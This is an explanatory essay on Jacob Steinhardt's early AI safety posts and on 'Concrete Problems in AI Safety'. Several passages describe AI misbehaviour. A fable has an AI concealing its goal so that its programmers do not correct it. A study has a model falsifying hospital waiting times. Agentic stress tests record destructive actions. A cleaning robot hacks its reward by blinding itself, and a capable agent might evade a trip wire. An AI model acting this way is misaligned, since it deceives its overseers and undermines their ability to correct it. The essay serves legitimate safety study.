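# Jacob Steinhardt's Early AI Safety Posts, 2015–2017, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

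## What are these posts, and what debate did they enter?

Between June 2015 and February 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford University, published three blog posts on how to make artificial intelligence safe. Steinhardt worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the first post, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt argued that AI should be built with the care engineers give to a bridge, and probably with further precautions. The other two posts, from early 2017, address the narrower concern that a system can predict very well what people do and still be wrong about what they want. Owain Evans, a researcher who builds computer models of human choice, co-wrote the last one.

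The posts are informal, and the only experiment in them is a small simulation. They matter largely for the later work that drew on them. A year after the 2015 essay, Steinhardt, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which names the essay as one of its inspirations. The 2017 posts reached new readers in 2018 as part of a longer series on teaching human values to machines.

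### A car that learns from a driver

The example of a car that learns to drive by watching an expert illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. Steinhardt mentioned it in one sentence of "Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification", and he and Evans returned to it a month later in "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning".

The car's software contains a *model*, a mathematical function that turns camera images into a prediction of what the driver will do next. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions match the *training data*, which are recordings of the driver.

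If all the recordings come from dry roads, driving on ice is an example of *distributional shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. A good record on dry roads is then weak evidence of how the car will drive on ice.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. For a self-driving car, it might add points for arriving and subtract many for hitting anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns, largely by trial and error, to act in a way that earns a high score. Someone normally has to write the rule first, and if the designer forgets to penalise frightening cyclists, the car's score won't drop when it frightens one.

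*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs in the other direction. The program starts from a record of the driver's situations $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, and works out which reward function $R$ would make those actions sensible. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, each candidate gets a probability

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R),$$

where $P(R)$ is how plausible the candidate looked beforehand and each factor in the product is the chance that a driver who wanted $R$ would have acted as this one did.

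The driver's reward function is not in the recordings, which show the braking but not the reason for it. Statisticians call a quantity that is part of the model but never observed a *latent variable*, and the program has to infer it.

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and *mis-specified* if none does. Suppose the car's model is built on the assumption that the driver sees everything on the road, but the real driver has a blind spot. Tuning the parameters cannot fix the model, because every setting includes that false assumption.

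### Publication and readers

All three posts first appeared on Steinhardt's WordPress blog, the essay on 24 June 2015. Later copies of the other two carry later dates, but the reference list in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) includes their original addresses, which date the post on latent variables to 10 January 2017 and the post with Evans to 7 February 2017. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) also dates the post with Evans to February 2017.

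Bounded Regret, the blog that readers now associate with Steinhardt, is a different site. Steinhardt published *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* there in January 2022 (Steinhardt, 2022). Most of what Steinhardt shared on the discussion site LessWrong between 2022 and 2025, under the account name jsteinhardt, links to Bounded Regret. It is unclear whether Steinhardt copied the three older posts to that blog.

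Steinhardt wrote the 2015 essay mainly for other AI researchers, using technical terms where they helped but otherwise trying to keep it accessible to outsiders. On an old Stanford web page, Steinhardt listed it beside essays such as "A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics" and "The Power of Noise". The 2017 posts are more demanding. The first is for anyone who fits statistical models and cares about something other than prediction, and its examples include whether smoking causes cancer and how bidders behave in timber auctions. Steinhardt and Evans wrote the second for people working on inverse reinforcement learning, hoping to help them anticipate certain failures.

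Both 2017 posts reappeared in November 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Rohin Shah, who put together the forum's sequence on value learning (having a system learn what people want from evidence instead of specifying it by hand), added a short note to each. According to Shah, earlier entries had established that a program cannot infer values from behaviour without some account of human biases, and that it cannot simply learn the biases and the values together. A researcher might then write a model of the biases by hand, but such a model will be incomplete and therefore mis-specified. Shah included Steinhardt's post to explain why this is a more serious problem than it seems.

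The note fits the posts well enough, but it came almost two years after them. Steinhardt did not write the first post as a reply to anything in the sequence, and its subject is broader than human bias. Shah also remarked that some of the worries in the second post are practical. For example, having only short stretches of data about each person would not be a problem if we knew what that person would do in every situation.

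### The two authors

Steinhardt worked at Stanford under Percy Liang. The research aim listed on Steinhardt's page was to design learning algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about. Part of this research concerned "contracts" for machine learning models, which are formal guarantees that hold across many possible kinds of input. These guarantees were meant to address the icy-road problem, so Steinhardt was already working on the fragility that the essay criticizes.

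Steinhardt also consulted part-time for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was then looking into the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) came out of that work, eight weeks after the essay. The conversation covered whether some computer security research that looked unimportant in the near term would become important once AI was far more capable, and whether anyone could usefully start on it already. Steinhardt pointed to formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists could verify low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range, but they lacked the mathematical tools even to state complicated requirements about the real world.

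Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commented on drafts of both the 2015 essay and the first 2017 post, so Steinhardt was developing these views in conversation with a possible funder of the research they recommend. After the doctorate, Steinhardt worked at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, then took a post in statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. In October 2024, Steinhardt posted a founders' letter introducing Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, Steinhardt mentions writing several position papers on research agendas for AI safety and names three. The list begins with "Concrete Problems" and does not include the 2015 essay.

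Evans had already worked on IRL. In 2015, Evans worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on adding detail to the models of human behaviour that IRL depends on. Evans had also co-written an online book about building models of agents, which included a tutorial on IRL. The second 2017 post lists pitfalls of IRL, but Steinhardt and Evans wanted the method to work and call it a promising route overall.

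### The debate of 2015

By the summer of 2015 the risks of AI had become a public topic. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published the bestseller *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than humans and the difficulty of controlling them. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit less than a year old, released an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Funders had set aside ten million dollars for such research. Steinhardt opened the 2015 essay with much of this. He took care to name AI researchers who were talking about risk (Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich) before the entrepreneurs Musk and Bill Gates.

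Baum (2016) wrote that many people in AI had responded poorly to the focus on superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". For these critics, the real problems included biased software, military robots and injuries from self-driving cars. Baum doubted that near-term and long-term AI were separate enough to justify the dispute. The title of Steinhardt's essay, which lists long-term and short-term challenges together, already suggests a similar view.

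Two groups had published quite different research agendas by then. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wrote the older one, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. As Steinhardt summarised it, MIRI concentrated on problems that remain even in simplified settings, such as when computing power is unlimited or the goal is easy to state. MIRI hoped to solve the simplified problem first and generalise later.

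The FLI's agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), accompanied the open letter. It drew on the views of many people who had attended a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and is broad as a result. It begins with questions in economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced. It then turns to computer science, which it splits into verification, validity, security and control.

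For a reader of Steinhardt, the most useful part of the document is its distinction between verification and validity. Russell and colleagues wrote that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". For example, φ could be that the road is dry, and ψ that the car stops within forty metres. Even if the proof is correct, the car can still be dangerous when the road is icy, because φ is then false. ψ may also be the wrong requirement, since the car could meet it by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. Their own example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. No proof can detect a bad requirement, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check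 ψ against.

In the agenda's long-term half, Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of AI surpassing human abilities is enough to justify a modest investment in researching it, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. To caution people who were confident that the chance was negligible, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. One of their long-term problems stays hard even in a simplified setting, and faster computers don't solve it. A system that rewrites itself would need to check that its successor is trustworthy, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from establishing in the obvious way that another system like itself is reliable.

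Steinhardt endorses neither agenda in the 2015 essay but calls both a big step in the right direction, all in one sentence. The essay doesn't explain the reservation. One possible reason, in MIRI's case, is that an idealised setting leaves out most of the engineering faults the essay lists, which are faults of statistical models trained on data. This is a guess, however, and Soares, one of the two people behind MIRI's agenda, commented on a draft of the essay.

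Steinhardt instead wanted MIRI, the FLI and everyone else with a research programme to explain why their problems deserved work, so that the best arguments and counterarguments could win out. Steinhardt cited short pieces by Christiano and Luke Muehlhauser as existing examples, but wanted more from academics with expertise in machine learning and AI. This was partly because Steinhardt thought that, without open discussion, researchers were unlikely to learn which pitfalls mattered most and so could not design research to prevent them. Steinhardt, then a PhD student, offered the essay as a first contribution of this kind and hoped other researchers would also write down their views.

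The call had not been fully met a year later, when Olah (2016) announced "Concrete Problems" on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Olah complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and said the worries needed grounding in real machine learning research.

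## Why did the 2015 essay say AI needs more than ordinary engineering care?

Steinhardt organized *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* around two questions: whether AI deserves the attention to safety that engineers give to other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it deserves further precautions. He answered yes to the first, even for the AI of 2015. He answered yes to the second more tentatively, and only for the long term.

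The case for engineering AI as carefully as a bridge is based on the ordinary statistical models that companies were already using, while the case for more care is based on two kinds of more capable system. Steinhardt called one "highly capable AI", which outperforms people in all or almost all domains, and the other "advanced AI", which falls short of that but handles far more complex and general tasks than any system of 2015.

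Steinhardt expected AI to be good for humanity on balance. He had some sympathy for the objection that it was too early to discuss the risks and that the discussion would go better once the field had advanced. He answered that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arrive in the medium term, and that work on them would often make existing systems more useful anyway.

### Four defects of learned models

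Steinhardt considered machine learning researchers skilled engineers and cited open-source tools such as Torch and Caffe as evidence. A programmer writes the training algorithm and can inspect it line by line, but training produces a model that nobody wrote. Steinhardt thought the field had no mature methods for engineering such models, which tended to have four defects.

Machine learning systems are opaque because each prediction depends on hundreds of thousands of parameters. Practitioners examined wrong predictions one at a time, looking for the inputs that had most influenced each one, which is laborious even for a narrow system. Models have grown since then, and even OLMo-3-7B, a small language model, has about seven billion parameters.

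Learned models are also monolithic, so engineers can't repair one part and leave the rest alone, as they often can with a conventional program. Dividing the task among several smaller models can make matters worse, because each model fits the particular inputs it saw in training, including the outputs of the model before it. Retraining one model can therefore disrupt all those that follow. Steinhardt described this problem with the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which he borrowed from D. Sculley and colleagues.

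To show that the models are fragile, Steinhardt cited work by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu on a named-entity classifier, a program that picks out names of people, places and organisations in text. It was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another, although a casual reader might not have noticed the difference between the two. This distributional shift raised the error rate about fivefold, from 8% to 42%. Techniques for adapting a model to new data existed, but they lagged well behind ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.

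The remaining defect is that the models are poorly understood, meaning that nobody can reliably predict when they will work. Theory gave guarantees for new data from the same source as the training data, and in some cases for slightly different data, but it offered almost no practical conditions under which a model would work on anything else. Steinhardt distinguished this from opacity, which concerns a model's current inner workings rather than its behaviour in new situations.

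People still made this complaint about later models. Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, later relayed Soares's view that nobody had been able to predict the specific capabilities of new AI systems. Soares did see real progress in explaining how networks work, such as Neel Nanda's discovery of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. But Soares thought researchers were still far from understanding language models the way engineers understand the systems they design.

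Steinhardt expected few of his colleagues to dispute the four defects. But he complained that AI was not yet getting even the care engineers give a bridge. Researchers put far less effort into fixing the defects than into making models more capable, while companies wanted to use the models where mistakes are dangerous.

### Five routes to a global catastrophe

Steinhardt considered only "global catastrophic" risks as grounds for extra precautions, meaning risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. An AI system that harms a few people is a legal liability, but he doubted that this should motivate a major effort. He described five possible global catastrophic risks and thought each was unlikely but not implausible.

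The first was cyber-attacks. They were becoming more common, and more physical devices were going online. Attackers with suitable software could, for instance, take over large numbers of cars and use them as weapons, perhaps quickly gaining a decisive military advantage. A small group could do this, so the attack would be hard to detect beforehand. If the group lacked computing power, it could first hijack other people's computers, and the largest such network by then had spanned 30 million of them. Steinhardt added that AI would be harder to control than nuclear or biological weapons because it needs no particular raw material. This applies more to copying a finished model than to training a large one, which requires specialised chips whose sale governments can restrict.

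Autonomous weapons could be cheap, small and manoeuvrable, which would make them hard to detect or defend against. Steinhardt had in mind miniature drones used by terrorists as well as governments, and he noted that a malfunction could also do great damage. He called it "mis-optimization" when a highly capable AI gains a lot of power and uses it to pursue too narrow a goal, at people's expense.

Steinhardt worried that AI could automate many jobs so quickly that governments might not have time to plan or carry out a response. The resulting spike in unemployment could reduce social stability around the world. The last candidate was opaque systems, and he blamed opacity for problems such as the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse and recovery of American share prices. In the long run, people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in the systems that run an economy or a government.

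Several of these catastrophes don't require the AI to malfunction. Making a hacking tool more reliable makes it more dangerous, and software puts more people out of work when it does their jobs well. The kind of engineering that makes bridges safe can't help much in these cases. This is a better argument for treating the two questions separately than any Steinhardt gave explicitly.

### Do five unlikely risks make a large one?

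Steinhardt gave two reasons to take the list seriously even if each item on it is unlikely. The total risk might still be large, especially if there are further risks nobody has identified. And a series of "near-misses" might point to some underlying principle that makes AI dangerous.

He attached no numbers to this, but it is easy to try some. If each of the five has a 5% chance of happening, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

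$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 0.23.$$

Independence is doubtful, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments and companies handle AI recklessly, that each catastrophe then has a 50% chance, and that none can happen otherwise. Each one still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one drops to just under 10%, because the catastrophes tend to come together. If they always came together, it would be 5%. This puts Steinhardt's two reasons in some tension. An underlying principle that makes AI dangerous would be a common cause, and for given individual risks a common cause usually makes the total smaller. (Discovering such a principle might also be a reason to raise the individual estimates, so the net effect could go either way.)

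Bad estimates are a bigger problem than correlation. If each of the five risks has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 25%, however they are related, and even 5% would justify a lot of precaution against a global catastrophe. But nobody measured the 5%. If the right figure is 0.1%, the total is at most 0.5%, and adding up the risks can't show which figure is right.

The five also differ in severity, since a spike in unemployment could meet Steinhardt's definition without killing anyone. They need different remedies too. Retraining workers, for example, would do nothing about drones. So the argument seems good enough to justify studying AI risk more closely, which is mostly what Steinhardt wanted, but it does not establish that any particular precaution is worth taking.

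### Why control may be hard

A serious risk would not need special research if the usual methods could control it. Steinhardt gave four reasons to think they might not.

An AI may be "agent-like", finding its own ways to reach a goal. This gives it a far larger range of possible behaviour than a bridge has, and people's intuitions may miss most of it. Steinhardt cited Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced agents with almost any set of values would develop certain drives.

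An AI's abilities may also change quickly, since it would learn from experience and probably run much faster than a human brain. Engineers usually improve a machine by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but the fix is of limited use if the machine has changed greatly since the failure.

Bensinger illustrates both points with a fable from a 2016 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. After an upgrade it proposes injecting them with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for drugs. After another upgrade it works out that it could alter brains to produce their own opiates. It can now also predict that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it keeps behaving in ways that reassure them. The drug penalty was enough for the AI's abilities at the time, but the programmers saw no sign of the later problem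 and so had no chance to correct it. The fable is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows how trial and error could fail without anyone being careless.

Steinhardt's next reason was that AI will work in open-ended domains. A safe bridge has to do only a few things, such as not fall down, and engineers can check for these using well-understood properties like tensile strength. People will want AI to do many things, and nobody knows of a short list of measurable properties that would make it safe at all of them. Russell and colleagues had described a similar problem that year, that of choosing the right requirement ψ.

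### Knowledge is easier to acquire than values

Steinhardt's remaining reason was that a system would not pick up good values as it became more capable. This supports the idea of mis-optimization, which would be much less likely otherwise. His argument has four steps.

1. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and it can find the mistake by comparing them with what happens.
2. A system with the wrong values need not make any wrong predictions. It could pursue a bad goal with great success and never observe anything that counts against the goal.
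3. People cannot simply supply the right answers, because they are often wrong about what they value. Learning values is therefore a matter of weak supervision at best, with only indirect or unreliable signals to learn from.
4. So knowledge, and the capability that comes with it, will improve more easily than values.

Steinhardt called this asymmetry fundamental, and not just a feature of the technology of 2015.

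The claim about beliefs is mostly right, but it applies only to beliefs the system gets to test. For example, driving on dry roads will not expose a self-driving car's false beliefs about ice.

The claim about values is easier to dispute. Developers decide what training rewards, and if half the examples reward decent conduct, training can penalize a wrong value as heavily as a wrong fact. But this feedback covers only conduct that people can see and judge. A system that behaves well because it has learned what its trainers want will score as highly as one that shares their aims, at least until it can behave otherwise without being penalized. I think the asymmetry still holds in a weaker form, because evidence about facts is available nearly everywhere, while feedback about values exists only where someone has arranged for it.

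The asymmetry is also a weaker claim than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Steinhardt summarised as the view that beliefs and values are independent of each other. Knowledge could still push a system towards some values and not others, as long as good values don't come automatically. Steinhardt disagreed with the orthogonality thesis "in its strongest form", without saying why, but thought that the difficulty of learning values often led to similar conclusions.

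### What language models changed

In 2015 programmers wrote nearly every system's goals by hand, and Steinhardt named early work on inverse reinforcement learning as the exception. Language models instead begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, much of it praise, blame and advice. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a model that learns to imitate human argument also learns the values implicit in it, so the supposed orthogonality of knowledge and values does not apply to language models. The paper gives the example of a model asked to maximise paperclip production, which might propose new molecular techniques but would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

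Matthew Barnett made a more careful case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Writers at MIRI had often illustrated the difficulty of AI safety with stories of wishes that go wrong. In one, a genie gets your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it, and in another, an enchanted broom floods the room while filling a cauldron. OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did not make such mistakes. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett concluded that developers would soon have a usable "human value function", which could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that MIRI had expected this to be hard and should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

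Much of the discussion misread Barnett as claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements, and that the hard part was shaping what it prefers. Barnett answered that he had not disputed this.

Bensinger argued much as Yudkowsky had, quoting an older MIRI example: people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. He also asked what problem programmers would solve by asking an AI what is good, when they could already ask a person. That is a fair question, and Barnett's critics were right that giving good advice does not make an AI an obedient agent. One commenter partly answered them by saying that developers can make a system reason in written language that people can check.

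*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* uses "acquiring values" to mean both learning an accurate description of what people value and having those values as one's own goals. Training on text teaches the description, because a model that mispredicts which acts people call cruel makes errors that training reduces. GPT-4's grasp of ethics is therefore roughly what one would expect from the first step of Steinhardt's argument. It does count against his worry that human judgements are too unreliable to learn from, at least for everyday morality. It is much weaker evidence about the "ideal long-term values" he also mentioned, which people may not have written down, or about what a model will do.

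### Do models act on what they know?

Another commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Researchers can't observe a preference directly, but they can compare a model's judgements with its choices.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested small language models on 248 scenarios. Each model judged what a character ought to do and, separately, chose what to do as that character. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office, and the average emergency wait is thirty-eight minutes. The state pays a bonus for waits below thirty, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on it. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when cast as Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the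 model acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. The lack of reasoning can't explain all the contradictions, however, because the model contradicted itself less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the scenarios, even though it still had no chance to reason before acting.

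For Steinhardt's argument, the most important result is that the models' knowledge came from pretraining, but whether they acted on it depended on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap between judgement and action, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made from the same pretrained model, had none that the test could detect. This fits the asymmetry, though it also suggests that the problem is fixable in models of this size, on multiple-choice tests. Asking a model to think about the stakes first also narrowed the gap, but it moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule when the rule would harm someone who was absent.

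Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten better-known models professed in a questionnaire with their choices in dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts, and found a correlation of only 0.32. When the researchers asked four of the models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, they were right 89% of the time, so the mismatch was not due to a lack of knowledge. The correlation for 47 human volunteers was also low, at 0.41. If a weak match between professed values and choices showed that a model had no real values, it would show nearly the same about people.

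Neither experiment let a model act freely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap "widens sharply" when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests set in imaginary companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure. These tests are better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it does. They still suggest that the paperclip example is too easy. Almost nobody has written in favour of turning people into paperclips, but human writing contains many accounts of people falsifying records, as well as condemnations of it.

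### Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt returned to the division between ordinary and extraordinary concerns in 2022, in a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI". This time he divided the subject by how people reason about the risks, rather than by how much precaution AI needs, as he had in 2015. He called the two approaches Engineering and Philosophy.

Engineering starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Philosophy starts from very advanced systems and uses thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips. Both sides worry about AI with the wrong objectives, but an engineer might cite Facebook's recommender system, while a philosopher would cite the arguments in *Superintelligence*. They also differ over distributional shift. Many on the Philosophy side see a self-driving car's trouble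 with unfamiliar roads as a temporary problem that more data will fix. They worry more about situations for which people could not provide the data even in principle.

The division between Engineering and Philosophy only partly matches the earlier one between ordinary and extraordinary precautions. The four defects of learned models belong to Engineering, and mis-optimization belongs to Philosophy. But Steinhardt had based his case about the risks of cyber-attacks and unemployment on extending current trends, which is an Engineering argument for extraordinary precautions.

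By his own account, Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, though with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about zero. He came to think that taking Engineering seriously requires paying attention to thought experiments. He explained why in the series' first main post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), which drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Machine learning systems had already changed in this way as they grew, so extrapolating only from current systems will miss some of the failures of future ones. Some of those failures might also appear too quickly for anyone to wait and see, which was his worry about trial and error in 2015.

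However, Steinhardt did not adopt the Philosophy view. He thought that its followers underrated experiments and that well-chosen findings about current systems carry over to future ones surprisingly well. If he is right, even someone concerned mainly with far more capable systems has reason to find out why a seven-billion-parameter model falsifies a hospital's waiting times.

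## How does the essay's research list compare with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"?

Steinhardt already thought in 2015 that work on current systems could make far more capable ones safer. He ended *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* with a non-exhaustive list of five research directions on which he believed researchers could make important progress immediately.

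### The essay's five directions

The essay's list starts with value learning, which is meant to ensure that programmers would not have to write a system's goals by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning was one framework for it, and Steinhardt hoped for others.

He also asked for work on weakly supervised learning, because people are too often wrong about their own values to label them reliably. A system could learn from people's behavior instead, but people often act immorally and their values change, so it might learn their failings along with their aims. Steinhardt therefore wanted better theory, especially guarantees that, under well-understood assumptions, an algorithm will recover a quantity it observes only indirectly.

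Formal specification and verification come next. Proving things about large systems was extremely hard, and so was stating what to prove. For example, it is unclear what formal language could express the fact that a program transcribes speech almost perfectly.

On transparency, Steinhardt thought it should be relatively easy to ensure that an AI has good effects if people can follow how it reaches its decisions, and relatively hard if they can't. He expected the most trouble from systems that decide through long series of computations.

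Strategic assessment and planning differs from the other topics on the essay's list because much of it is not machine learning. Steinhardt wanted people to study particular risks, such as how attackers might use machine learning, and to look for risks not yet identified. He thought economists, security experts and policy specialists should do some of this work alongside AI researchers.

None of the five comes with an experiment that a reader could go and run.

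### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposes experiments for every problem on its list. It covers only accidents, in which a designer has some task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where in the process the mistake occurs, and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

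| Problem | Where the mistake enters | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The designer writes the wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | The designer writes the wrong objective | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | The designer can judge results, but only at a cost that rules out doing it often | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
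| Safe exploration | The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else it should leave alone. One general remedy is to penalise change itself. The robot's score in state $s_i$ would become

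$$R(s_i) - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which it started, $d$ measures how different the two states are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Unfortunately, this robot would resist changes that other people make. It might take a book from a visitor and put it back on the shelf. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings. The standard measure counts how many distinct outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses scores only one bit.

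Reward hacking has several general causes. One is that a cleaning robot can check the office only through its own cameras, so a reward for seeing no mess also rewards not looking. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Capping the reward would limit some extreme strategies, but it wouldn't stop the robot from looking away from the mess.

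For scalable oversight, the main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the verdict of a careful inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is an even easier way to predict it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts to see whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every attempt.

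Exploration is dangerous because a learning agent must sometimes try actions whose results it doesn't know. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but rules like this work only when few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them. Other approaches include practising in simulation and exploring only where the agent can recover from mistakes, as a drone can when it is high in the air.

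Distributional shift also creates the danger that a system will be confident when it is wrong. For example, an office robot that has never seen a pet might wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to recognize situations their training hadn't prepared them for. Much of their discussion concerns mis-specified models, a topic Steinhardt returned to in 2017.

### What the paper took from the essay

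The paper cites the essay twice. One citation supports the remark that accidents occur in almost any kind of engineering but may be particularly important to address in AI. The other is in a survey of related efforts. Amodei and colleagues noted there that two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, had written informally about AI safety, and that these postings "provided inspiration for parts of the present document", but they did not say which parts.

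Any more specific link is an inference. The best candidate is fragility, a defect of learned models listed in the essay that closely matches distributional shift. Steinhardt's influence is easiest to see in the paper's pages on distributional shift, where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites his technical work with Liang on estimating a model's errors without labelled data, and the article by Sculley and colleagues that he had quoted in 2015.

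"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also includes weak supervision, under scalable oversight, where it suggests that people give a system rough hints or overall statistics instead of judging each decision. But a footnote traces much of the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning to an informal essay on Christiano's blog, so Steinhardt is probably not the main source for scalable oversight. Side effects and reward hacking both resemble what Steinhardt had called mis-optimization, but on a much smaller scale.

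"Concrete Problems" gives the rest of his list less prominence. Value learning has no heading of its own, although inverse reinforcement learning appears as one possible technique for several of the problems. Verification appears as a way to prevent some reward hacks. Transparency and policy each get a line in a list of related problems, as does the deliberate misuse of AI, which had been central to Steinhardt's worries about cyber-attacks and drones. The paper also adds safe exploration, which was not on Steinhardt's list.

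The change in scope matters more than any single item on the lists. Steinhardt had reserved extra precautions for risks of global catastrophe, which excluded accidents as small as a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues covered accidents of every size, and thought larger ones were harder to gauge but still worth preparing for.

### Why leave out the extreme scenarios?

The omission was deliberate. Many AI researchers at the time did not want to discuss long-term risk. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Baum for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia that summer where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

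Amodei and colleagues thought they could do without stories about superintelligent agents, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. They expected practical faults in current methods to become more important as AI became more capable and autonomous, so research on those faults was likely to help with both short-term and long-term risks. The paper's two announcements reflect both concerns. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical" and noted that some were already going into Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, while Olah described them as long-term research questions.

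The same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI set a harder standard in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, requiring solutions to work even for systems much more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They had in mind guarantees as strong as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

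Some of the ideas in "Concrete Problems" would fail this test. One was to train an agent so that it cannot understand how its reward is produced. Another was the "trip wire", a planted weakness that stops the agent if the agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and do something less obvious instead.

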